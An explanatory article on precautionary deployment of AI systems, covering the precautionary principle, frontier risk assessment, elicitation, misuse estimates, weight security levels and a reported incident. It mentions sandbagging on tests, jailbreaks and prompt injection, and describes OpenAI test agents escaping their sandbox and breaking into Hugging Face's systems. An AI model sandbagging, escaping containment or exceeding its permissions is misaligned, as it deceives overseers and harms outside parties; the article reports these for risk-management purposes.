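# Precautionary deployment of AI systems: risk assessment, security planning and simulation testing before release

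## What a precautionary approach to deployment means

Precautionary deployment means keeping an AI system out of use until its developer has looked for ways it could cause harm, secured it, tested it in simulated situations and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Deployment means putting the system to use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. The word "precautionary" comes from environmental and public-health law, where people have argued since the 1970s about how to handle products that may be dangerous but have not yet been proven so. Most of the tests and controls come from safety engineering, which has long been used in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

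### From training to release

Some organisations that deploy AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models themselves. Many more build somebody else's model into their own product or process. A bank might give it to its loan officers, for example, or a shop might use it in the chat window on its website. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, addresses both groups. He tells buyers to apply the same safety thinking as builders, because a company that buys its software still designs the business process around it.

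A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data. Further training makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff then often start using the model for real work such as writing code, and this internal deployment can begin well before any announcement. The developer may next give selected customers access, and usually then opens the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Some developers publish the weights instead, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Unlike a model kept on the developer's servers, published weights cannot be withdrawn once others have downloaded them.

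In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices drawn up for that year's AI Safety Summit, the UK government warned that a dangerous system can do damage without being released, through a leak, a theft or an accident during internal deployment. It therefore suggested assessing risk before training as well as before release, and again whenever a model gains something new, such as access to outside tools, which may let a model that only writes text in one product move money in another.

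### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. A forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, was part of West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s.

Governments agreed on the best-known wording of the precautionary principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse states from taking cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle does not cover trivial or easily repaired harm, or call for ruinously expensive measures. It also does not oblige a government to take any particular measure.

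In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped convene the meeting. The participants wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, with no requirement that the threat be serious. They placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They also addressed companies and scientists as well as governments, and called for examining every alternative, including not going ahead.

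The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how to apply the principle. An authority may invoke it only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to settle how large the risk is. The authority then weighs the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, chooses measures in proportion to the protection it wants, and revisits them as the science improves. Sometimes the appropriate response is a research project or no action at all. European law already treated medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the manufacturer showed otherwise. For other products, the Commission would shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer only case by case.

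### The weak form and the strong form

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) distinguishes the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. Under the weak form, which appears in the Rio Declaration, a government may act before the evidence is complete, and uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the strong form, a government restricts serious threats by default, and whoever introduces the risk must show that it is acceptable before the restriction is lifted. Sachs describes the effect as a default "hold".

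American law at the time placed the burden of proof on companies in some cases and on regulators in others. A drug company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and Sachs blamed that choice for crippling chemical regulation.

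The strictness of the strong form depends on what the proponent must prove. Nothing could meet a standard of zero risk, and Sachs rejects versions that require it. A legislature could instead require proof that there is no substantial risk, or that the benefits outweigh the harm. The remedy can also vary. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) borrowed a scale of remedies from his colleague Richard Stewart. At the weakest end, uncertainty should not block regulation. Stricter versions require a margin of safety, then the best available technology. The strictest prohibits an activity until its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein regards the weak form as a sensible truism and the strong form as paralysing, because doing nothing also carries risks.

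Lawyers have since applied the precautionary principle to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, argues that the principle now covers dangerous technologies in general, and that scientific uncertainty about AI's threat to humanity could in theory trigger it. That argument concerns states' obligations to one another, whereas precautionary deployment is mostly something a company does with its own product. It follows the strong form of the principle, in which the developer must show that the risk is acceptable before the system is released.

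An AI developer that follows only its own policy both supplies the proof of safety and judges it, whereas with a new medicine a regulator judges the proof the company supplies. In 2023 the UK government partly addressed this weakness by including outside verification and notice to the authorities among its suggested practices, but it made neither compulsory.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and what remains

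A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a flaw in a payment tool or a model's knowledge of how to break into computers. Risk combines how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses (likelihood) with how bad it would be (severity). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, rather than from ISO 31000, a general business standard in which risk includes opportunities. The paper is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time.

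The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

Sunstein gives the example of a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. Multiplying probability by deaths gives one expected death, the same as for an accident certain to kill one person, yet a government might reasonably spend far more to prevent the catastrophe. The calculation also requires estimates of both probability and harm, and the developer of a new AI system may have neither. The European Commission accepted that assessors may assume the worst case when they have little data. It pointed out that combining many such assumptions will overstate the risk, but doing so gives some assurance that nobody has understated it.

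A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training, filtering, limits on access or monitoring. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and deciding whether to release a system means deciding whether that risk is acceptable. Residual risk is rarely zero, and the Commission told authorities not to aim for that. One standard the UK government offered was that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase also used in other safety fields.

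### Five steps and a refund agent

Applying the precautionary principle to AI deployment involves five steps: assessing the risks, securing the system, testing it in simulation, deciding whether to release it, and releasing it in stages. No single standard prescribes this exact sequence, and a team that finds a fault in simulation goes back to risk assessment or security. As a hypothetical example, an online shoe shop wants an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools) to answer customers and issue refunds without staff involvement. The shop gets about 100 refund requests a day, averaging €60 each.

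To assess the risks, the shop writes down what could go wrong. The agent could misread the returns policy, accept a false claim about a missing parcel, deny refunds to customers who are owed them or reveal another customer's address. A fraudster could also type text that the model treats as an instruction from the shop, which is known as prompt injection. Zunger suggests picturing the AI as a room full of well-meaning but inexperienced new hires and asking what you would let them do. Few shops, for example, would give new hires unlimited access to the till.

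**Secure.** The payment system, ordinary software outside the model, will refund only the card that paid for the order and never more than the order's price. It stops all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches €8,000. This limit reduces the severity of fraud but not its likelihood. If someone posts a working trick on a forum overnight, the shop loses at most €8,000 before a person has to look.

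The shop simulates deployment by building a copy of its order system, with imaginary customers and no real money, and running 5,000 conversations through it. Some customers are honest, some are confused and some are thieves. In the first run, a customer who opens two chats about the same parcel gets two refunds, a problem nobody had listed. Without changing the model, the shop makes the payment system reject a second refund on any order, then runs all 5,000 conversations again.

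The shop then decides whether to deploy the agent. Before testing, it had set a limit of one wrong payment per 100 requests. The second run produces 30 wrong payments in 5,000 requests, or 0.6 per 100. At 100 requests a day, the shop would lose about €36 a day, plus an unknown chance of losing €8,000 in a day. The manager responsible for those losses accepts them in writing. The manager could instead have sent the agent back for more work or limited it to answering questions, with no power to make payments.

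**Staged release.** The 5,000 simulated conversations were based on the shop's guess at how customers behave, so the agent starts with one chat in twenty, and staff approve each refund. If the real error rate is close to the simulated one, the shop gives the agent more chats and phases out the approvals. If not, the shop withdraws the agent's access to refunds and staff take over again, which is called a rollback. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

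The shop's risks are easy to assess because its agent has only a few tools and the worst outcomes are mostly financial and quick to list. A frontier model has no fixed purpose, and the company releasing it doesn't know who will use it. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of such systems remain immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Most of the standards that might help date from the time of narrow AI, when systems were built for one task. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends layering several approaches, including threat modelling (working out who could cause a harm, and by which steps), tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting.

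### Bans, pauses and quality assurance

Unlike a ban, a precautionary hold ends when the developer meets the conditions attached to it. If the developer never reduces the residual risk to an acceptable level, the hold has the same effect as a ban. The European Commission thought a total ban disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others.

Precautionary deployment governs how models are used, whereas a pause in development stops new ones from being made. A developer can therefore hold back one model while training the next. But a model can also do harm before release, so the UK government's precautions include readiness to pause development as well as deployment if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are in place.

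Ordinary quality assurance is the easiest of the three to confuse with precaution, since both consist largely of testing. Quality assurance checks whether a product meets its specification. If the refund agent replies within two seconds, stays polite and gets 994 requests in 1,000 right, it might pass. A precautionary reviewer examines the other six and how a determined thief could exploit them. The distinction is somewhat less clear with AI, because error is part of how these systems work. Zunger advises teams to expect more testing and less coding than in traditional software, and to include test cases for confused users and attackers as well as for the intended uses.

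### Release early, watch, repair

Much of the technology industry grew up with the opposite approach, summed up in Facebook's old motto "move fast and break things". A company releases a product as soon as it basically works, watches how people use it and fixes what breaks. This is often sensible for a photo-sharing app, because faults show up quickly, a fix can reach every user within hours, and millions of people will try things that no test team would think of. The shoe shop could do the same by switching its agent on for everyone on Monday and checking the refund total on Friday. It would learn a good deal that week, and most of the losses would be its own. But if an AI system leaks a home address or helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, other people are harmed, and the fix may come too late for them.

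## Risk assessment before release

The developer of a frontier model cannot list its hazards as easily as the shoe shop could, so the largest companies follow a written procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' usual practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contain each company's own rules. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

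Companies divide up the work differently, but it usually includes these steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Research, past incidents, expert advice, intended and unintended uses | A list of harms to investigate |
| Build threat models | The list of harms and expert knowledge of each field | Scenarios (who, how, and which steps are hardest) and capability thresholds |
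| Choose indicators | The scenarios and their hardest steps | Tests, each with a score that will prompt a closer look |
| Run capability evaluations | The model, set up to perform as well as possible | Scores, and a judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Scores, numbers of likely attackers, past losses | Expected harm without safeguards |
| Add safeguards | Each route to harm | Measures matched to the routes, with evidence of how well they work |
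| Estimate residual risk | Expected harm and the evidence on safeguards | The remaining risk, for whoever decides on release |

Google DeepMind groups these steps under risk identification, inherent risk assessment and risk mitigation. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds safeguards.

### Which hazards make the list

Before looking for hazards, assessors need to settle what the system is for, who will probably use it and how much risk would be acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal a team might set at this point. They also want developers of frontier models to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Researchers have compiled a growing number of lists of AI harms that can help with this, some covering a single subject such as mental health or deepfakes.

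OpenAI then tracks a capability closely only if someone can describe a plausible path from it to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria in the 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

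OpenAI put other hazards on a second list, for research. One is a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction. The list also includes nuclear weapons, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The company removed political persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

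OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation. An accident that killed 200 people would be covered by this document but would not qualify as "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

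Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a threshold can't be enforced if it can't be tested. But it also sidelines the least understood hazards, which are the ones the precautionary principle was invented for. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies. One of the experts criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how the companies had chosen their risks, and thought the focus was out of touch with actual harms, including deaths. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, but no single case of that kind could reach a threshold of thousands of deaths. OpenAI says in a footnote to the Preparedness Framework that it deals with many smaller harms by other means, and that it set the threshold high so that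 the worst risks would get enough attention.

### Building a threat model

A risk such as "cyberattack" is too vague to test, so developers build a threat model that specifies the attackers, their steps and their means. They usually do this with relevant specialists, who, according to the Frontier Model Forum, draw on historical cases and on what they expect future models to be able to do. The specialists then look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers today. If they think novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators will test whether the model can supply those skills. They would need a different test to find out whether it can help someone steal a weapon.

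OpenAI distinguishes between harm that a malicious user causes with the model's help and harm that the model causes without anyone asking it to. Limiting public access would not prevent the second kind, which could happen during internal deployment.

The threat model is also the basis for the capability thresholds. OpenAI sets two for each area it tracks. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger. For biology and chemistry, this means meaningfully helping people with basic technical training to create a known threat. At "Critical", the model creates an unprecedented kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical agent. In AI research, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical would be that, for several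 months, each new generation of models took a fifth of the time to develop that it took in 2024.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added an earlier set in certain fields, called Tracked Capability Levels, according to an update to its original announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the danger once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches the critical level. This gives the company some time to prepare.

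Even experts are guessing when they identify an attacker's bottleneck. If they pick the wrong one, a model can fail every test and still help the attacker with a step that nobody examined. Two models that each fail the tests may also succeed when used together, with one supplying the ideas and the other the practical detail.

### Choosing what to measure

A threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" has no unit of measurement, so evaluators need a substitute they can score. They also need results quickly, and a full laboratory study of novices takes far longer than a set of automated questions. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers, and sets in advance the score on each evaluation that may indicate the model has crossed a threshold. When it wants more evidence, it consults human experts, commissions outside evaluators or pays for laboratory studies.

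Scores on a good indicator rise with the ability that matters and still have room to rise. Once the best models all score close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and evaluators have to write harder questions. They also vary the wording, because a model that fails one version of a question may answer another correctly. The Frontier Model Forum's examples from 2025 include LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, and WMDP, whose questions cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber misuse without asking for the dangerous information.

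Developers can use some indicators during training. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower value means better prediction. If perplexity on scientific papers drops much faster than it did for earlier models, the developer has reason to begin testing early and, if the tests confirm that the model is more capable, to tighten security for the rest of training. Nobody can yet reliably predict from such a drop what the finished model will be able to do.

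### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. An evaluator who asks a question once learns what a casual user would get, but a determined attacker will rephrase the question, give the model tools and keep trying for weeks.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures and will investigate further if it gets at least 70 right. The ordinary version of the model refuses 60 questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly, so it scores 36%, well below the threshold. The developer then tests a version trained not to refuse, and it gets 85 right. The ordinary version's refusals had hidden this knowledge, and an attacker might get past them with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training.

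Refusals are only one cause of low scores. A model may also lack a web browser or a program for running code, or have too little time to reason. It may lack scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, check its work and make several attempts. Poor elicitation of this kind almost always makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Leaked test questions can raise scores, so evaluators check the training data for them.

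OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. If it plans to publish the weights, it may also need to train the model further on the dangerous subject, since anyone who downloads them could do the same. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the testing effort to the attacker in the threat model. A lone amateur may have only public jailbreaks, while a well-funded group could remove the safety training. The tested version should also be the one that will be released, or very close to it, because later training can change the result.

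Even a thorough test's results go out of date, because people outside the developer often find better ways to use a model within months of its release, and new tools become available to it. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvement and putting an expiry date on results.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so an unexpectedly low score deserves as much attention as a high one. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

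A model that scores well on virology questions might still be of little help to a novice in a lab. OpenAI accepts in its Frontier Governance Framework that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model that the company considers Critical in any area. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

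### Comparison with a model already assessed

Full testing is expensive, and many of the models developers release are smaller or only slightly better than the last. Developers often compare such a model with one they have already assessed, running the same automated tests on both under the same conditions. This takes only days, while detailed tests of bottlenecks can take a couple of weeks, or longer if they reveal something worrying.

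A new model can pass a risk assessment if it performs worse than a model the developer has judged safe without safeguards, or about as well as a model that is safe only with certain safeguards, provided the new model will have similar ones. If the new model is far below any threshold, a modest gain over the older model may not matter, because even a large measurement error would still leave it below the threshold.

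The method is least reliable close to a threshold, where a gain of a few points could mean that a model can now complete a dangerous task it used to fail. General tests also miss new kinds of ability. A model that has learned to interpret video of laboratory work may be more useful to a novice than its predecessor, even if it scores lower on written biology questions. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences may deserve close examination despite doing poorly on general knowledge.

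Small improvements can also add up across releases. If each of six releases scores 4% above the one before, the sixth scores about 27% above the original, even though no single comparison looked alarming. Some developers guard against this by deciding in advance how large an improvement, or how long an interval, will trigger another full assessment.

The older model's assessment may also be wrong, because its testers elicited its capabilities poorly or because users have since found better techniques. The mistake then carries over to the assessment of every model that relies on the comparison.

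### Putting numbers on misuse

A test result describes the model. To get from there to expected harm, an assessor also needs to know something about the world outside: how many people might try to misuse the model, how often, and what happens when they succeed. For misuse, the calculation is:

expected loss per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

The following figures are invented. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyberattack five times a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $4 million, the expected loss is $80 million a year.

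Now a company releases a model that saves the groups time and improves their work. Each group makes 7.5 attempts a year, and 3% succeed. Together, the groups make 1,500 attempts a year, succeed 45 times and cause $180 million in losses, $100 million of which is due to the model. A safeguard that removes 80% of that added loss leaves a residual risk from the model of $20 million a year.

The calculation looks precise, but every input is an estimate. Changing them one at a time gives the following results:

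| Change to the example | Added loss per year | Left after the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $20 million |
| The model leaves the success rate at 2% | $40 million | $8 million |
| The success rate with the model is 5% | $220 million | $44 million |
| Each success costs $20 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| The model attracts 100 new groups | $190 million | $38 million |
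| The safeguard removes only 50% | $100 million | $50 million |

The uncertainty grows much faster when several inputs vary together. A cautious assessor might assume 400 groups, each making 10 attempts a year with the model, a 5% success rate and a loss of $8 million per success. An optimist might assume 100 groups, six attempts, 2.5% and $2 million. If both keep the baseline attack rate and success rate, the optimist estimates an added loss of $10 million a year and the cautious assessor estimates $1.28 billion. No single input differs by more than a factor of four, but the results differ by a factor of 128. If the optimist also expects the safeguard to remove 95% of the added loss and the cautious assessor expects 50%, the estimated residual risk ranges from $500,000 to $640 million a year.

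Averages can mislead too. If one success in 500 shuts down something vital and costs $10 billion, the average loss per success rises from $4 million to about $24 million. Data on past losses would not reflect this risk if such an event had never happened before. For biological weapons, where successes are extremely rare and one could be catastrophic, nearly all the expected harm may come from such events.

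The exercise does at least show which disagreement matters. In the example, the answer depends more on the loss per success than on the success rate, so the assessor might learn more from a week spent on insurance records than from another week of testing the model. The exercise also forces people to write down assumptions that a phrase like "moderate risk" would hide. But a company that publishes the $20 million figure without the range makes its decision look much safer than the evidence supports.

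The Frontier Model Forum lists similar inputs and suggests asking domain experts and forecasters how a demonstrated ability would change the chance of harm. In 2025, it found no agreed method for turning the results of even realistic tests into estimates of real-world risk. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates probability and severity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, although it describes the resulting risk tiers in words. OpenAI is still in the early stages of learning how to assess manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against it than testing before release.

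### Test scores and real attacks

The success rate is the hardest input in the formula to get from a benchmark. Answering questions about a laboratory procedure is very different from carrying it out, and a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text, leaves out much of what a real intruder faces. A controlled trial gives a closer estimate. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with the model or with only ordinary online resources, give both groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare how many in each group finish; the difference is the uplift.

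Such trials need many participants. In a hypothetical trial of 200 novices, half use the model. Six of the 100 without it complete the task, compared with nine of the 100 with it. The measured uplift is three percentage points, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about minus four to plus ten. These results are consistent with the model slightly reducing the success rate or nearly tripling it. The effect is not statistically significant, but a developer would be wrong to treat that as proof of safety.

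The setting can distort the result in the other direction, because organisers give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the right materials, which a real attacker would have to find for themselves. Participants may also work with a harmless substitute because using the real thing would be illegal or unsafe. A trial is therefore better at measuring how much a model helps with one stage of an attack than at predicting how many attacks will follow.

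Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had explained that repeating these trials for every model may not be feasible, because they take so many resources, and may not even be informative. It proposed running them periodically and applying the results to comparable models. This is reasonable if models change slowly, but if they improve a good deal between trials, the developer is again relying on comparison with an older model, with the weaknesses described above.

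### Safeguards and residual risk

OpenAI chooses safeguards based on its threat model. For each plausible route to harm, staff name the measures that should block it and decide how to test them and how effective they must be. To guard against a malicious user, the company might rely on the model's refusals, on monitoring that catches people before they do too much damage, or on giving access only to customers it trusts. If the threat is a model that causes harm by itself, the company might show that the model lacks the necessary skill or that its permissions do not allow the harmful action.

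The percentage of requests that a safeguard blocks in a test is rarely the percentage of harm it prevents. If a filter stops 80% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries five wordings of the same request has a 67% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each try is independent. A filter with the same score on single requests would do much better if the account were closed after the second blocked request. This is why the 80% in the worked example refers to loss.

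OpenAI compiles the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which lists the routes to harm, the measures against each, how well those measures work, the remaining risk and any gaps in the information. The Safety Advisory Group reads this report alongside the one on capabilities. OpenAI also applies safety margins, and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, its staff record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning.

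OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, praises the 2025 version for being clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so they commit the company to little. Two reviewers could agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small.

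### What reviewers find missing

Most of the leading Western developers now publish a frontier AI safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy and lists capability thresholds among the elements the policies share. Practice varies much more. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and failed Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

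These grades depend largely on what companies disclose. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does poor work or does not publish its work. The panel had very little material to review for the companies with the lowest grades.

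The panel's criticism of thresholds is easier to check, because the thresholds are public. They are rarely quantitative, so an outsider can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. For example, "meaningful" help to a novice could raise their chance of success from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 20%. The panel wants measurable thresholds tied to levels of risk.

A numerical capability threshold does not fully settle whether to release a model, because it marks what the model can do, while the decision depends on how much harm is likely and how much is tolerable. A developer could set a threshold of exactly 70% on a test and still have no argument for why 70% is dangerous and 65% is not. Comparison with human experts is one way to anchor the threshold. If a novice using the model performs far below an expert on the key tasks, developers may conclude that lack of expertise is still a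 bottleneck. But this assumes that people well short of expert level pose little danger, which needs to be justified for each threat.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that some new practices in frontier AI fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. They sort the unsolved problems by cause: scientists have not agreed on an answer, AI practice conflicts with established standards, or people agree on what to do but companies do it poorly. Better science will not solve the last kind of problem, but companies can start addressing it now, for example by listing foreseeable misuse.

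The panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Outside testers take part, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of them, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants it and such evaluation is "available and feasible". OpenAI went further in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules that include disclosure of conflicts of interest and arrangements for publication.

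Internal deployment is the other large gap. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing related to use by its own staff, and it said outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI's framework does cover important agents used only inside the company, and it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Below that level, employees may use a new model for weeks before any outside tester finishes examining it.

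## Security planning

A developer's estimate of residual risk is valid only while the developer controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safety training, and a model that escapes its test environment can do harm before the developer has added any safeguards. A security plan therefore has to cover access to the model as well as the model's own access to other systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers.

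### Assets, attackers and a response

Planning starts with a list of what needs protecting:

| Asset | What could go wrong | Who might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Somebody copies the model and alters it | Criminals, states, employees, the model itself |
| Training and test environments | A model reaches outside systems, or an intruder tampers with its training | The model, intruders, a contractor who sets up a test badly |
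| User data | Private conversations or addresses leak | Criminals, prying employees, a user who tricks the model |
| Tools the model may use | The model sends money, deletes files or changes code without permission | Fraudsters, or the model acting in error |

The planner then asks what access and resources each attacker starts with. A remote criminal needs a way in, whereas an employee already has a password. An intelligence service may have years to work and can recruit an employee. A model under test starts inside the organization's systems, with a computer to use and, in some tests, instructions to break into something.

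The company then sets a level of protection for each asset by deciding which of these attackers it must be able to stop. Stopping all of them would be very expensive, and each added restriction slows down the researchers who work with the weights every day.

The company then pays people to attack its defences, and repeats the exercise as its systems change. OpenAI observes in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that gaps often come from human error, or from several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks. A passed test may therefore be weak evidence of security two months later.

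Finally, the company prepares for the defences to fail. It decides who receives alarms, who may stop a run without asking permission, whom to tell outside the company and who must agree before work restarts.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, the report lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop, and sets benchmark measures for each level.

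| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Most of the work since then has gone into the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres. It assumes an attacker with the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg reports that an SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and that the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States make reaching SL5 a national project, partly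 because AI models will make weaker attackers more capable.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI systems, listing 44 attack vectors and defining its own five levels of protection. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. A company can use it to work out what a given level of protection would require, but not which level to choose.

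Outsiders have little information about which security level a developer has reached. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, says that this is not publicly stated anywhere and gives the speaker's own estimate. It adds that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though companies were moving away from this. Independent reviewers have not provided the missing information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four outside organisations now working inside OpenAI will examine, and none of the assignments tests whether a thief could take the weights.

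A high security level would also not have prevented the July incident, because the levels describe how hard it is to steal a model. In that incident, OpenAI's model attacked other people's systems while its weights stayed in place.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. OpenAI and METR each published an account of the break-in on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's is a technical report, and METR wrote its account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research.

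The agents were working on ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag exercise that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working break-in and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from doing such work because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. However, they could all fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's internal network.

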